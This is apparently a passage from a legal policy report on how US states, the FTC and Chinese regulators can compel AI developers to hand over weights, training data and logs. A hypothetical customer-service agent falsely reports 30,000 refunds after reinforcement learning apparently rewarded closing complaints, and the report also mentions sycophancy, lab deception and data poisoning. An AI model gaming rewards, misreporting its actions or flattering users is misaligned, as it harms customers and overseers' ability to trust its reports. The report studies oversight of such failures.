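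In its most detailed recent ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (9 November 2026), the Ninth Circuit found some parts of two California climate disclosure laws probably constitutional and others probably unconstitutional. The laws require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court treated these reports as commercial speech because they are factual and concern the company's own activities. The court also credited studies showing that such reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

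The requirement to report emissions from suppliers and customers failed strict scrutiny, as did the requirement to report a company's climate-related financial risks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the risk reports required companies to predict future laws and lawsuits and to judge how climate change should affect business strategy. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is preliminary, and one of the three judges partly dissented.

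Under this line, the state can more easily require an AI developer to report when it trained a model, what data it used and which incidents have occurred than to forecast catastrophic risk, though a safety regulator might value the forecast more. The state could argue that a developer's tests of its own model are closer to emissions readings than to speculation about future climate policy. That seems right for test results.

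### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 is the first major test of these rules for AI. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, the approximate number of data points and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. Developers do not have to hand over the datasets themselves. Hattingh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries, while xAI sued.

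Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training disclosure law on 4 March. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought the required summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare products, but he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the lenient *Zauderer* test. He also thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning once the parties had gathered evidence on whether the summaries are useful.

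xAI's property claim failed for lack of detail. Bernal acknowledged the importance of datasets in AI development, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), but found that the claim was unlikely to succeed as the company had written it. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company that wants a court to protect a secret has to give the judge some idea of what it is, if necessary under seal.

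On appeal, xAI argues for strict scrutiny, which Judge Bea's dissent in the Oregon drug case would have applied to a duty to explain price increases. A brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil-society groups compares the summaries to ingredient labels and argues for the lenient test. It draws on the scholar Robert Post, who holds that commercial speech is valuable mainly because it circulates accurate information, so compelled disclosure of facts can serve the First Amendment. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also favours relaxed review.

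The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November, nine days after the climate ruling, and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The climate ruling should help California, because the sources and dates of a developer's data are facts about its own operations. xAI can probably best challenge the questions about how each dataset serves the model's "intended purpose", because answering them comes closer to giving an explanation. California also has no studies comparable to the emissions studies to show that summaries change what customers do.

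Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad win for xAI would endanger the public-disclosure rules in state frontier-AI laws. Such a win would do less damage to subpoenas. xAI tries to distinguish the Oregon case by arguing that a duty to report to the government differs from a duty to tell the public, which could make it harder for xAI to resist a confidential demand later.

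### When confidentiality is not enough

Keeping disclosures confidential resolves most objections about trade secrets, but not always those about freedom of association. California used to require charities to give the state attorney general the names of their major donors, supposedly in confidence. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–3 in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the donor forms online. It also collected names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to start an investigation, when it could have subpoenaed the few charities it suspected.

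A targeted subpoena can also raise constitutional problems. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) describes *First Choice v. Davenport*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously on 29 April. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded donors' names and employers from an anti-abortion charity. The Court held that the demand itself harmed the charity's rights, despite promises of confidentiality, and that the charity could go to federal court without waiting for a state judge to enforce the subpoena. The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

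Weights do not identify anybody's donors or members, so these cases offer developers little help in withholding them. The cases could help more with logs. A request for every conversation in which users discussed a protest or a union would discourage people from having such conversations, and a developer could plausibly argue this in court. A request for the logs of one malfunctioning agent would be much less likely to discourage them.

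### A subpoena for a frontier model's weights

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle complaints, and the agent falsely tells 30,000 customers that it has refunded them. A state consumer-protection office suspects that reinforcement learning rewarded the model for closing complaints whether or not customers got their money back. The office subpoenas the developer for the weights of the model and its previous release, the customer-service training environments and reward records, and the logs of the affected conversations.

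The developer might first argue that the state's subpoena law covers only "documents" and that weights don't qualify. This argument would probably fail unless the statute is unusually narrow, because courts have long accepted that parties can be made to produce electronic data.

The developer would then argue that the weights are not relevant, because the logs already show what the agent told customers and a law against deception may apply whatever the cause. It could also cite AuditBench, where tools that looked inside the models added little. The office would reply that it is trying to establish the cause, since the retailer's own instructions might be to blame. Comparing the model's internals with those of its previous release is much more useful for that purpose. Under *Morton Salt*, the office does not have to prove that the weights will settle the matter. Still, the reward records are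 more obviously relevant, and a judge might order those first.

Security is the developer's best argument. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and no court could recover the copy. Few state offices have computers that could keep out a foreign intelligence service, and the misposted charity forms show that an office can also release confidential records by mistake. The office can best respond by not taking a copy. Its experts could test both versions on the developer's premises, under a court order protecting the secrets, and leave with only the results. OpenAI agreed to a similar arrangement in copyright litigation, which let the authors' lawyers inspect training data on a secured computer with no internet connection.

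On-site testing also defeats most of the property claim, because the developer keeps its information secret and loses no sales. The Supreme Court held in *Hurtado v. United States* (1973), a case about jailed witnesses, that giving evidence is a public duty and that the government does not take property by requiring it.

Testing on site also raises a difficulty because a subpoena normally makes a company produce what it already has, while the office wants to use the company's machines and perhaps its engineers. When the FBI sought an order in 2016 requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, Apple argued that this was an unreasonable burden and compelled speech. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled the question in that case. The office's demand would be easier to defend legally if it brought its own experts and test code.

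The developer could also argue that the office is punishing it for its model's political views. Courts take such claims seriously when there is evidence. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Texas's attorney general from enforcing a demand for a media watchdog's records, because the demand appeared to be retaliation for its reporting. There is little evidence of retaliation in an investigation into missing refunds.

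The customers' privacy is easier to protect, because the office can ask for conversations with the names removed. In the copyright litigation, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations in that form.

A judge would probably enforce most of this subpoena, with the weights staying in the developer's building. The developer would have a much better chance of resisting it if the office had demanded every checkpoint, insisted on taking copies away or planned to publish what it found.

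## The Federal Trade Commission: civil demands and orders to delete models, 2019 to 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is the federal agency best placed to send an AI developer a subpoena like the one in the refunds example. It has no authority over banks, but it can investigate almost any other for-profit company, licensed or not. It questioned OpenAI about training data in 2023, and since 2019 it has ordered several companies to delete models built with data they should not have had.

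### From resolution to courtroom

The FTC's main tool in consumer cases is the civil investigative demand. Under section 57b-1 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the agency needs only "reason to believe" that a person may hold material relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. The person need not be a suspect, so the FTC could send a demand to a developer's cloud provider or to the contractor that rated its model's answers. It can demand documents, answers to questions, testimony and physical objects.

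Under the FTC's procedural rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2023), the commissioners must first pass a resolution authorising compulsory process. Any one of them can then issue a demand under it. Within 14 days the company must meet FTC staff and bring somebody who understands its data systems. It has 20 days to petition the Commission to limit or quash the demand, and the Commission has 40 days to rule. A petition pauses only the parts of the demand it challenges. It also becomes public, while the investigation usually stays secret, so a company that objects may reveal that it is under investigation.

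These deadlines can be extended. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, filed its *Petition to Quash* (2026) on 16 January 2026 against a demand dated 20 May 2025, almost eight months earlier.

If a company refuses a demand, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to order compliance. The company faces no automatic fine for refusing and is in contempt only if it disobeys the court. In 2022 the FTC took Match Group to court to enforce a demand for documents about whether its dating site OkCupid had given users' photos to an AI company.

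Someone at the company who knows the facts must swear that the company has produced everything the FTC demanded. This gives the FTC an advantage over outside auditors who rely on a company's word, because an executive who hid a training run from the FTC would risk prosecution for lying under oath.

If FTC staff send a company nothing in writing for 12 months, the company no longer has to keep evidence for the investigation, even if nobody has told it that the investigation is over. The FTC could therefore lose model checkpoints it needs if it moves slowly.

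### Documents, data and objects

Congress defined "documentary material" with a list that includes books, records, memoranda, charts and "other document". Nothing on that list resembles model weights, which can be several hundred billion numbers. The FTC's rules also include electronically stored information, which covers "data or data compilations stored in any electronic medium". Model weights easily fit this definition because an investigator can get information out of them by running the model. Checkpoints, datasets, logs and the code of a reinforcement-learning environment fit it too.

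The statute also covers "tangible things", which include electronic media under the rules. If a developer persuaded a court that weights were not a document, the FTC could still ask for the drive that holds them, so the definition of a document matters less.

The FTC may be unable to use a file it receives. A reinforcement-learning environment, for example, may depend on other software that only the developer has. The FTC's rules let it demand material for "inspection, copying, testing, or sampling", and staff could reasonably rely on that phrase to run a model or to draw examples from a dataset too large to copy. The FTC may use access orders, which open a company's files to its investigators, in competition cases, but the rules forbid them in investigations of unfair or deceptive practices. In those investigations, testing a model on the developer's own computers would probably require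 an agreement with the developer. Senior FTC staff can make one because they have the authority to modify the terms of a demand.

Under the rules, a company may withhold only legally privileged material, lawyers' working papers and material covered by a statutory exemption. It must produce everything else without redaction, including trade secrets. An FTC official called a custodian then keeps the material and decides how many copies to make. That gives the developer of a frontier model another reason to negotiate for on-site testing.

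### What the FTC asked OpenAI in 2023

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand, which became public when The Washington Post published a leaked, partly redacted copy (ArentFox Schiff, *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*). The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive practices in handling personal data or in exposing people to harm, including harm to their reputations, as ChatGPT sometimes invented damaging claims about real people.

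The demand contained 49 questions and requests for 17 categories of documents, according to Foley & Lardner. CIO Dive reported that the FTC asked for a detailed description of the data used to train each large language model since mid-2020. The agency also asked where OpenAI had obtained the data, what kinds of content it included and how the company vetted its sources. Other questions covered how the company handled risks, retained personal information and connected to other companies' software.

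These were sensible questions about what went into a model. A description of the training data would help an investigator decide what to request next, but nobody could use it to measure which examples caused a false statement, the way Paulo and colleagues measured which examples caused bad advice. None of the published accounts describes a request for the weights.

More than three years later, there is no public account of what OpenAI produced or how the investigation ended. Under federal law, material that the FTC obtains by compulsion is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. MuckRock's *FTC Investigation of OpenAI* (2025) shows that in March 2025 someone nevertheless requested all the FTC's records of its investigation of OpenAI for anticompetitive practices, and that the agency acknowledged the request.

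### The 2025 study of companion chatbots

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the agency to order companies to answer written questions even when it suspects no one of breaking the law. The FTC uses these orders to study industries, and its rules forbid using them to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. The penalties for ignoring one are more automatic than for a civil investigative demand. After a notice of default and a 30-day grace period, a company owes a penalty for each day of delay, according to the FTC (2025). The daily penalty is currently less than $1,000, so ten years of refusal would cost under $4 million. The FTC can also seek a court order, which would be the better option.

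In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, about chatbots that people use for companionship or advice, and gave them 45 days to reply. The template, the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), covers much more of a model's development than the reported parts of the 2023 demand. The FTC asked each company about the "data corpus" behind every model it had built and how it had trained, fine-tuned and tested the model. It also requested the system prompts for the 25 most popular characters in each age group. It asked which safety measures, including retraining and fine-tuning, the company had considered before release, and why it had rejected any of them.

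Most of these requests call for "documents sufficient to show" the answer, which gives the company some choice over what to send. In one important request, however, the FTC asked for all documents on concerns that employees or contractors had raised about a product's harmful effects. ChatGPT fits the order's broad definition of a companion product, and the order covers the period from January 2022. On a natural reading, OpenAI therefore had to hand over anything its expert testers had written about harmful flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Those documents would show whether OpenAI should have caught the problem.

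An examiner would need more than the FTC requested in its order to find out why the update flattered people. The FTC did not ask for weights, checkpoints or the datasets themselves. A full answer about fine-tuning might describe the reward based on thumbs-up clicks, but the FTC did not specifically request the reward records.

The companies' answers are not public. The FTC said it would report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so any eventual report would be of little use for finding out what went wrong in a particular model.

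### Orders to delete models

The FTC's most drastic remedy is algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete a model built with wrongly obtained data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model is partly a product of its training data, so a company that deletes only the data keeps much of what it gained.

| Company | What the FTC said it did wrong | What it had to delete |
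|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Collected data through a Facebook personality quiz that falsely promised not to take identifying details | The data, and algorithms or equations that came from them |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept photos after people deactivated their accounts | Those photos, face data from users who had not consented, and models developed with users' data |
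| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Collected data from children under 13 through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The children's data, and models built with them |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely shoplifters | Photos and videos of shoppers, and models derived from them |

The wording of deletion orders became broader and more practical after the first case. The Everalbum order introduced the term "Affected Work Product" for "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the data (Mintz, 2024), and gave the company 90 days to destroy them.

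Companies show that they have complied with FTC deletion orders mainly through sworn statements. Everalbum had to state in writing to the FTC, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the models, and the Rite Aid order also required a sworn statement. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies that had received its images to delete them and anything derived from them. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt and did not contest the case, so its order had little practical effect. None of these orders required an outside expert to search the company's systems for surviving copies. A sworn statement provides some deterrence, but a model can be copied in minutes, and a copy on an old server is easy to overlook.

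Rite Aid's case differs from the other three because the FTC's main complaint was that the system worked badly. The FTC said the chain had not taken reasonable steps to prevent false matches, which led employees to go after innocent customers. If the FTC can order deletion on that ground, it could in principle also order the deletion of an AI model that is dangerous for reasons unrelated to the source of its data.

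The current Commission seems less willing to order deletion. Law360 reported that Commissioner Mark Meador said in 2026 that people regard deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", but that the Commission had not ruled out any option. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement in which OkCupid and Match agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices.

### Could the FTC delete a frontier model?

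The legal basis for these orders is largely untested because companies have usually agreed to them in settlements. The FTC can order a company to stop an unlawful practice, and courts have long accepted additional terms that are reasonably related to the violation. The FTC can argue that a company that keeps selling a model built from misused photos is still profiting from the misuse. A company that contested an order could cite *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the agency's power to seek injunctions did not let it recover money. The company could argue that destroying a model, though not a payment, similarly punishes past conduct.

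The FTC's argument is convincing for Everalbum's face recognition, which depended heavily on users' photos, but much weaker for a large general model. Suppose a developer trained a chatbot on trillions of words, including a million messages it had unlawfully collected from children. Because the chatbot was built "in part" from those messages, the standard wording would require deleting all of it, even if they made no measurable difference. The same wording might also require deleting later models trained on the chatbot's answers. A court could well find this disproportionate.

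The developer could train a replacement without the messages, but for a frontier model that might take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. "Machine unlearning" is cheaper. It adjusts the weights so that the model no longer shows the effect of particular data, but researchers have often restored supposedly removed knowledge with a little extra training. If the developer has published the weights, deletion is no longer possible because nobody can recall the copies.

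Deletion also destroys evidence. Once a model and its checkpoints are gone, nobody can run the comparisons that would show whether training caused a failure. People harmed by the model may not have sued yet, and a 90-day deletion deadline gives them little time to find out they were harmed. FTC orders commonly let a company keep material that another government agency requests or a court requires, but the request or court order must come before the deadline.

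In the Cambridge Analytica case, Britain's data-protection regulator searched the company's London offices and seized its servers in 2018, before the FTC ordered deletion. The regulator could therefore study the firm's methods, whatever happened to any remaining copies under the FTC's order, and it reported in 2020 that they were mostly well-known techniques.

The FTC could reduce the conflict by banning use of a model immediately but delaying its destruction, with an independent custodian holding a sealed copy until related cases end. This would be worse for the people whose data the company misused, since a model can memorise parts of its training data. It would still be better than letting a developer destroy the best evidence against it to comply with a deletion order.

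### When an AI failure is unfair or deceptive

To act in these cases, the FTC must classify the company's failure as deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, in a way that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has to choose early because a civil investigative demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that applies, although a broadly worded Commission resolution is enough to give the company this notice.

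If OpenAI had advertised GPT-4o as honest, the FTC could call the model's sycophancy deceptive and prove this from the advertisements and the model's answers, without examining the reward signals. To call the sycophancy unfair, the FTC would need evidence of substantial harm, and OpenAI would point out that it withdrew the sycophantic update within days. A model that deceived its developer in a laboratory test might be very worrying without injuring any consumer. The cause of a model's behavior matters more when the company has made promises about its training, or when the FTC must decide what the company should change.

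The best reason for the FTC to analyse a model's data as well as its outputs is that outputs often cannot show which part of a system is to blame. Some politicians object to the agency looking into training at all. In a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), Senator Ted Cruz asked what would make the FTC shift from reviewing a model's outputs to analysing its data, and whether it planned to evaluate the data used to train language models.

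The FTC has since narrowed what it treats as unfair. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of helping customers produce fake reviews. The resulting order barred the company from selling a review-writing service but did not require it to delete a model. The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the agency will now require evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* interprets the decision as rejecting cases based mainly on speculation about how customers might misuse a product. This narrower standard makes it harder to bring a case over a dangerous capability that has not yet harmed anyone.

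The FTC may also be broadening its idea of deception. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement warning that companies might be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. That theory would give the FTC a strong reason to demand evidence about training. Investigators could not easily prove steering without the system prompts, the fine-tuning data and the instructions to the people who rated the model's answers. In October, Curi (2026) reported in Axios that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over that year's safety incidents, under a headline that described the subject as "consumer harms".

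## China: filing, inspection and training-data disclosure since 2022

Chinese regulators can question an AI company about its training data without suspecting a violation or going to court. They also test most public chatbots before launch, a power no American agency has. The main aim is to control political content. There is no public evidence that officials have used these powers to take a company's model weights or a complete training dataset.

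### The 2022 filing system

The system began with rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in news feeds or search results. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022, and Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated them in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship.

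Article 24 applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", meaning roughly that they could sway large numbers of people or bring them together to act. Within ten working days of starting such a service, the provider must file its name, the type of algorithm and a safety self-assessment. Officials must accept a complete filing within 30 working days. Formally, the rule requires registration after launch rather than a licence.

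Article 28 also requires providers to preserve network records, cooperate with inspections and give officials the technical and data support they need. A company that files false information faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The rules leave the penalty for refusing to help inspectors to other laws. The original Cybersecurity Law of 2017 set fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for obstructing a lawful inspection.

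The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022, and they contained very little. Weibo, a social media company, explained its list of trending searches as a sum of popularity scores multiplied by a coefficient. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) used the registry's user manual to show that companies give officials more than the public sees. Companies must name each dataset used to train the model and its source, and upload their safety assessment. Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry apparently did not give the government direct access to algorithms or code, although some observers had thought it did.

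### Article 19 of the Interim Measures

In July 2023, seven agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires public services that can shape opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. Article 19 contains the main inspection power. In the translation published by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, it requires providers to explain the source, scale, type, labelling rules and "algorithm mechanism" of their training data, and to provide "necessary technical, data, and other support and assistance".

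AGORA's English copy of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has "models" where the Chinese text has "scale", which could lead readers to think that Article 19 expressly covers models. The article doesn't mention weights, checkpoints or reinforcement-learning environments. To obtain them, officials would have to rely on its phrase about necessary support. That phrase easily covers a sample of the data or a test on the company's own computers. Whether it covers a copy of the weights is less clear, but a company that needs the CAC's goodwill to stay online has little reason to argue.

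Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. If a provider breaks the Measures and no other law sets the penalty, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply. Suspension would hurt a large chatbot company far more than the fines. Article 20 provides for technical measures against foreign services, such as blocking, but these would not give regulators any records.

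### How a chatbot gets its filing number

A Guangzhou company that has trained a chatbot and wants to offer it to the public first completes the older algorithm filing online, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the municipal government's guide for local companies. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes this stage as largely a formality.

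The company then requests a large-model filing form from the CAC's provincial office. It describes its training data, how the algorithm works and how it moderates content. It attaches a safety assessment, the rules its data labellers follow, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials two kinds of test account, one with its additional moderation and one without.

The second account helps testers tell whether a failure comes from the model or the filter. If the chatbot gives a forbidden answer only when moderation is off, the model has a fault that the filter is hiding. Outside testers of GPT-4o could not test with moderation off, but the second account still gives only black-box access.

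Provincial officials review the company's papers and test its model. If they are dissatisfied, the company changes its papers or its model and resubmits. Once they approve, the national CAC repeats the review and testing before it issues a filing number, and a company that fails at this stage has to file again. Qian writes in *China's AI Landscape* that the process typically takes two to five months. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC has outsourced some testing and that a company may have to fine-tune its model several times. Officials do not publish what they test, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the priority.

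Scholars disagree about whether the filing requirement amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that lawyers have seen many companies merely having to register their assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who says officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model's safety. The repeated rounds of testing for public chatbots support Sheehan's view. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies have given up.

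By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing, up from 190 in August 2024. Another 955 applications that use an already filed model had completed a simpler registration, which requires no safety assessment report. These figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 generative tools on the separate, older algorithm register in April 2025.

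The filings contain little information about how a model changes after launch. Qian analysed more than 6,000 records and found that they list families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. Developers rarely refile when they release a new version. Officials seem to stay in touch with companies after launch, but the registry would probably not have recorded an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

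### Sampling the training data

The most detailed Chinese rules on training data are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, sets out the standard's tests. Before collecting data from a website or other source, a developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category covering 29 risks from inciting subversion to violating copyright, the developer may not use the source. The developer checks again after collection.

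| What the evaluator checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with keywords or classifiers | At least 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Records of data the company collected itself | At least 1,000 items | Every item has a collection record |
| The model's answers | Drawn from a bank of at least 2,000 questions | 90% acceptable |

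An outside evaluator who followed these methods would need access to the dataset itself, not just a description like the one the FTC requested from OpenAI. But the standard is only recommended, and its sampling methods are in an appendix marked "for reference". Companies can run the tests themselves as part of their safety assessment. There is no public record of how often officials draw their own samples.

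A sample of 4,000 can estimate the overall share of unacceptable material to within about a percentage point, but it is very unlikely to include rare, dangerous examples. If somebody had planted 250 poisoned documents among a billion, each sampled item would have a 1 in 4,000,000 chance of being poisoned, and the whole sample would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including at least one. The automated check of 10% would include about 25 of them, but a filter for banned content would probably pass any that looked harmless. The bad-advice experiment showed a similar weakness in filtering by apparent harm.

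The record-keeping rules would be more useful to an investigator. Developers must keep collection records for data they gather, contracts for data they buy and proof of permission for users' conversations. An investigator who had identified a harmful example could use those records to find out where it came from and what else the developer took from the same source.

CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu also helped draft the standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

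### What officials have obtained

| Evidence | What the rules allow | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Perhaps access, as "necessary" support | No confirmed handover |
| Training data | An explanation, and probably samples | Companies describe their data in filings; no confirmed handover of a full dataset |
| Labelling rules | An explanation | Companies submit the rules when they file |
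| Reinforcement-learning environments and reward records | An explanation of how the algorithm works, and perhaps access | No known demand |
| Deployment logs | Data support, and records of illegal use that the provider discovers | No known use to trace a fault to training |

Chinese developers including DeepSeek publish the final weights of some models, so officials would not need to demand them. Officials would still need the company's help to get unreleased checkpoints and the training data.

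The known enforcement cases required much less access. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator, in 2026 over the labelling of AI-generated content. An inspector can spot a missing label by looking at the app. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) attributes that year's increase in enforcement partly to the labelling rules.

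Companies also enforce the rules on one another. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, telling the developers that they lacked the necessary licences (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*).

### Political control and safety investigations

The first group of risks in the 2025 standard concerns "socialist core values" and includes inciting subversion and harming the national image. CSET judged that the main purpose of an earlier draft was to stop content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The draft of a companion standard on training data, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, treated criticism of Party rule as a safety problem.

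The same powers could still help trace an ordinary safety failure. Suppose a filed chatbot begins to encourage users' delusions after an update. Officials could ask how the company had changed its training data and algorithm. They could also compare its current labelling rules with those it submitted before launch, to see whether it had started telling labellers to reward flattery. The FTC would have no such baseline unless it had already investigated the company.

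Comparing the old and new versions of the model would be harder, because the company might not have kept the old one. The standard requires backups of data and models, but for business continuity. Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires providers that find illegal content to report it and correct the problem, for instance by training the model further. Further training may fix the fault, but it also overwrites the old version, which is evidence, unless the company saves a copy first.

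Officials' limited technical expertise is another constraint. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. They still see the registry as a foundation, because it helps officials learn what they do not know and what to demand next. They point out that China's early internet controls also looked clumsy before the government gradually tightened them. Bit Wise suggests that the power to keep a model offline could one day be used to address the risks of the most advanced AI.

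Some of the compliance may also be only on paper. Qian found that dozens of local governments pay companies for each filing. By 2025 Shanghai's Xuhui District offered up to 5 million yuan, 50 times the maximum fine for a false filing under the 2022 rules. A large number of filings may therefore show that companies want subsidies, and is weak evidence of how closely anybody has examined their models.

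Other governments could copy the useful parts without the censorship. Testing a model with and without its filter works equally well for questions about dangerous chemistry, and regulators can require records of where data came from without a list of forbidden opinions. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training, but not to pass a government test before release.

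Chinese officials have begun to pay more attention to such risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about misuse of open models and loss of human control in that year's AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 3.0, published in September 2026, extends to AI agents, according to Mills. The frameworks are guidance, and version 2.0 recommended logging and the ability to return to an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Both measures would help an investigator if companies followed the advice.

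### Unreleased models and the newest rules

Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore use a powerful unreleased model to write its own software for a year without filing the model with regulators. If the model misbehaved in an internal test, Article 19 would not apply.

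Ethics rules issued in April 2026 partly fill this gap. Universities, research institutes and companies must have an ethics committee review AI projects before they start, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* lists highly autonomous decision-making systems for dangerous settings among the high-risk projects. But a company's own committee can do the first review, and a review held before a project starts cannot examine the resulting model.

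Other recent changes give regulators little additional access to unreleased models. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mention AI for the first time but impose no new requirements on developers. Rules on AI companions have been in force since July and cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction. Providers must conduct a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the University of Cologne.

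China still had no dedicated AI law in September 2026 (Global Times (2026), *China’s top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases*). In November, the National Data Administration proposed 12 measures on data for AI, which would encourage companies to pay for data and clarify who is liable when data is transferred (高 (2026), *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展*).

The police and state security agencies have a broader power that extends to unreleased models. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 lets them demand data to protect national security or investigate crimes, after following "strict" approval procedures, and requires organisations to cooperate. The article is not limited to public services, and a file of weights is data. No public report describes its use against an AI developer, though a national security investigation would probably stay secret.

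## Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2026

The United States also has a national-security law, the Defense Production Act, that lets officials question companies they do not suspect of wrongdoing. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the government could get what it needed from industry. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used the act in Executive Order 14110 to require AI developers to report their largest training runs, the first federal requirement of its kind. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the act is still in force, and its wording covers much more than reports.

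### The power in section 705

Most of the Act concerns supply. Title I lets the President make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, and Title III provides loans and purchases to expand production, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. To use either title well, the government has to know what industry can make, and Section 705 gives the President the power to obtain that information.

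The U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* allows the President to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The President may also require reports, make a company keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". A 2003 amendment confirmed that the power extends to studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

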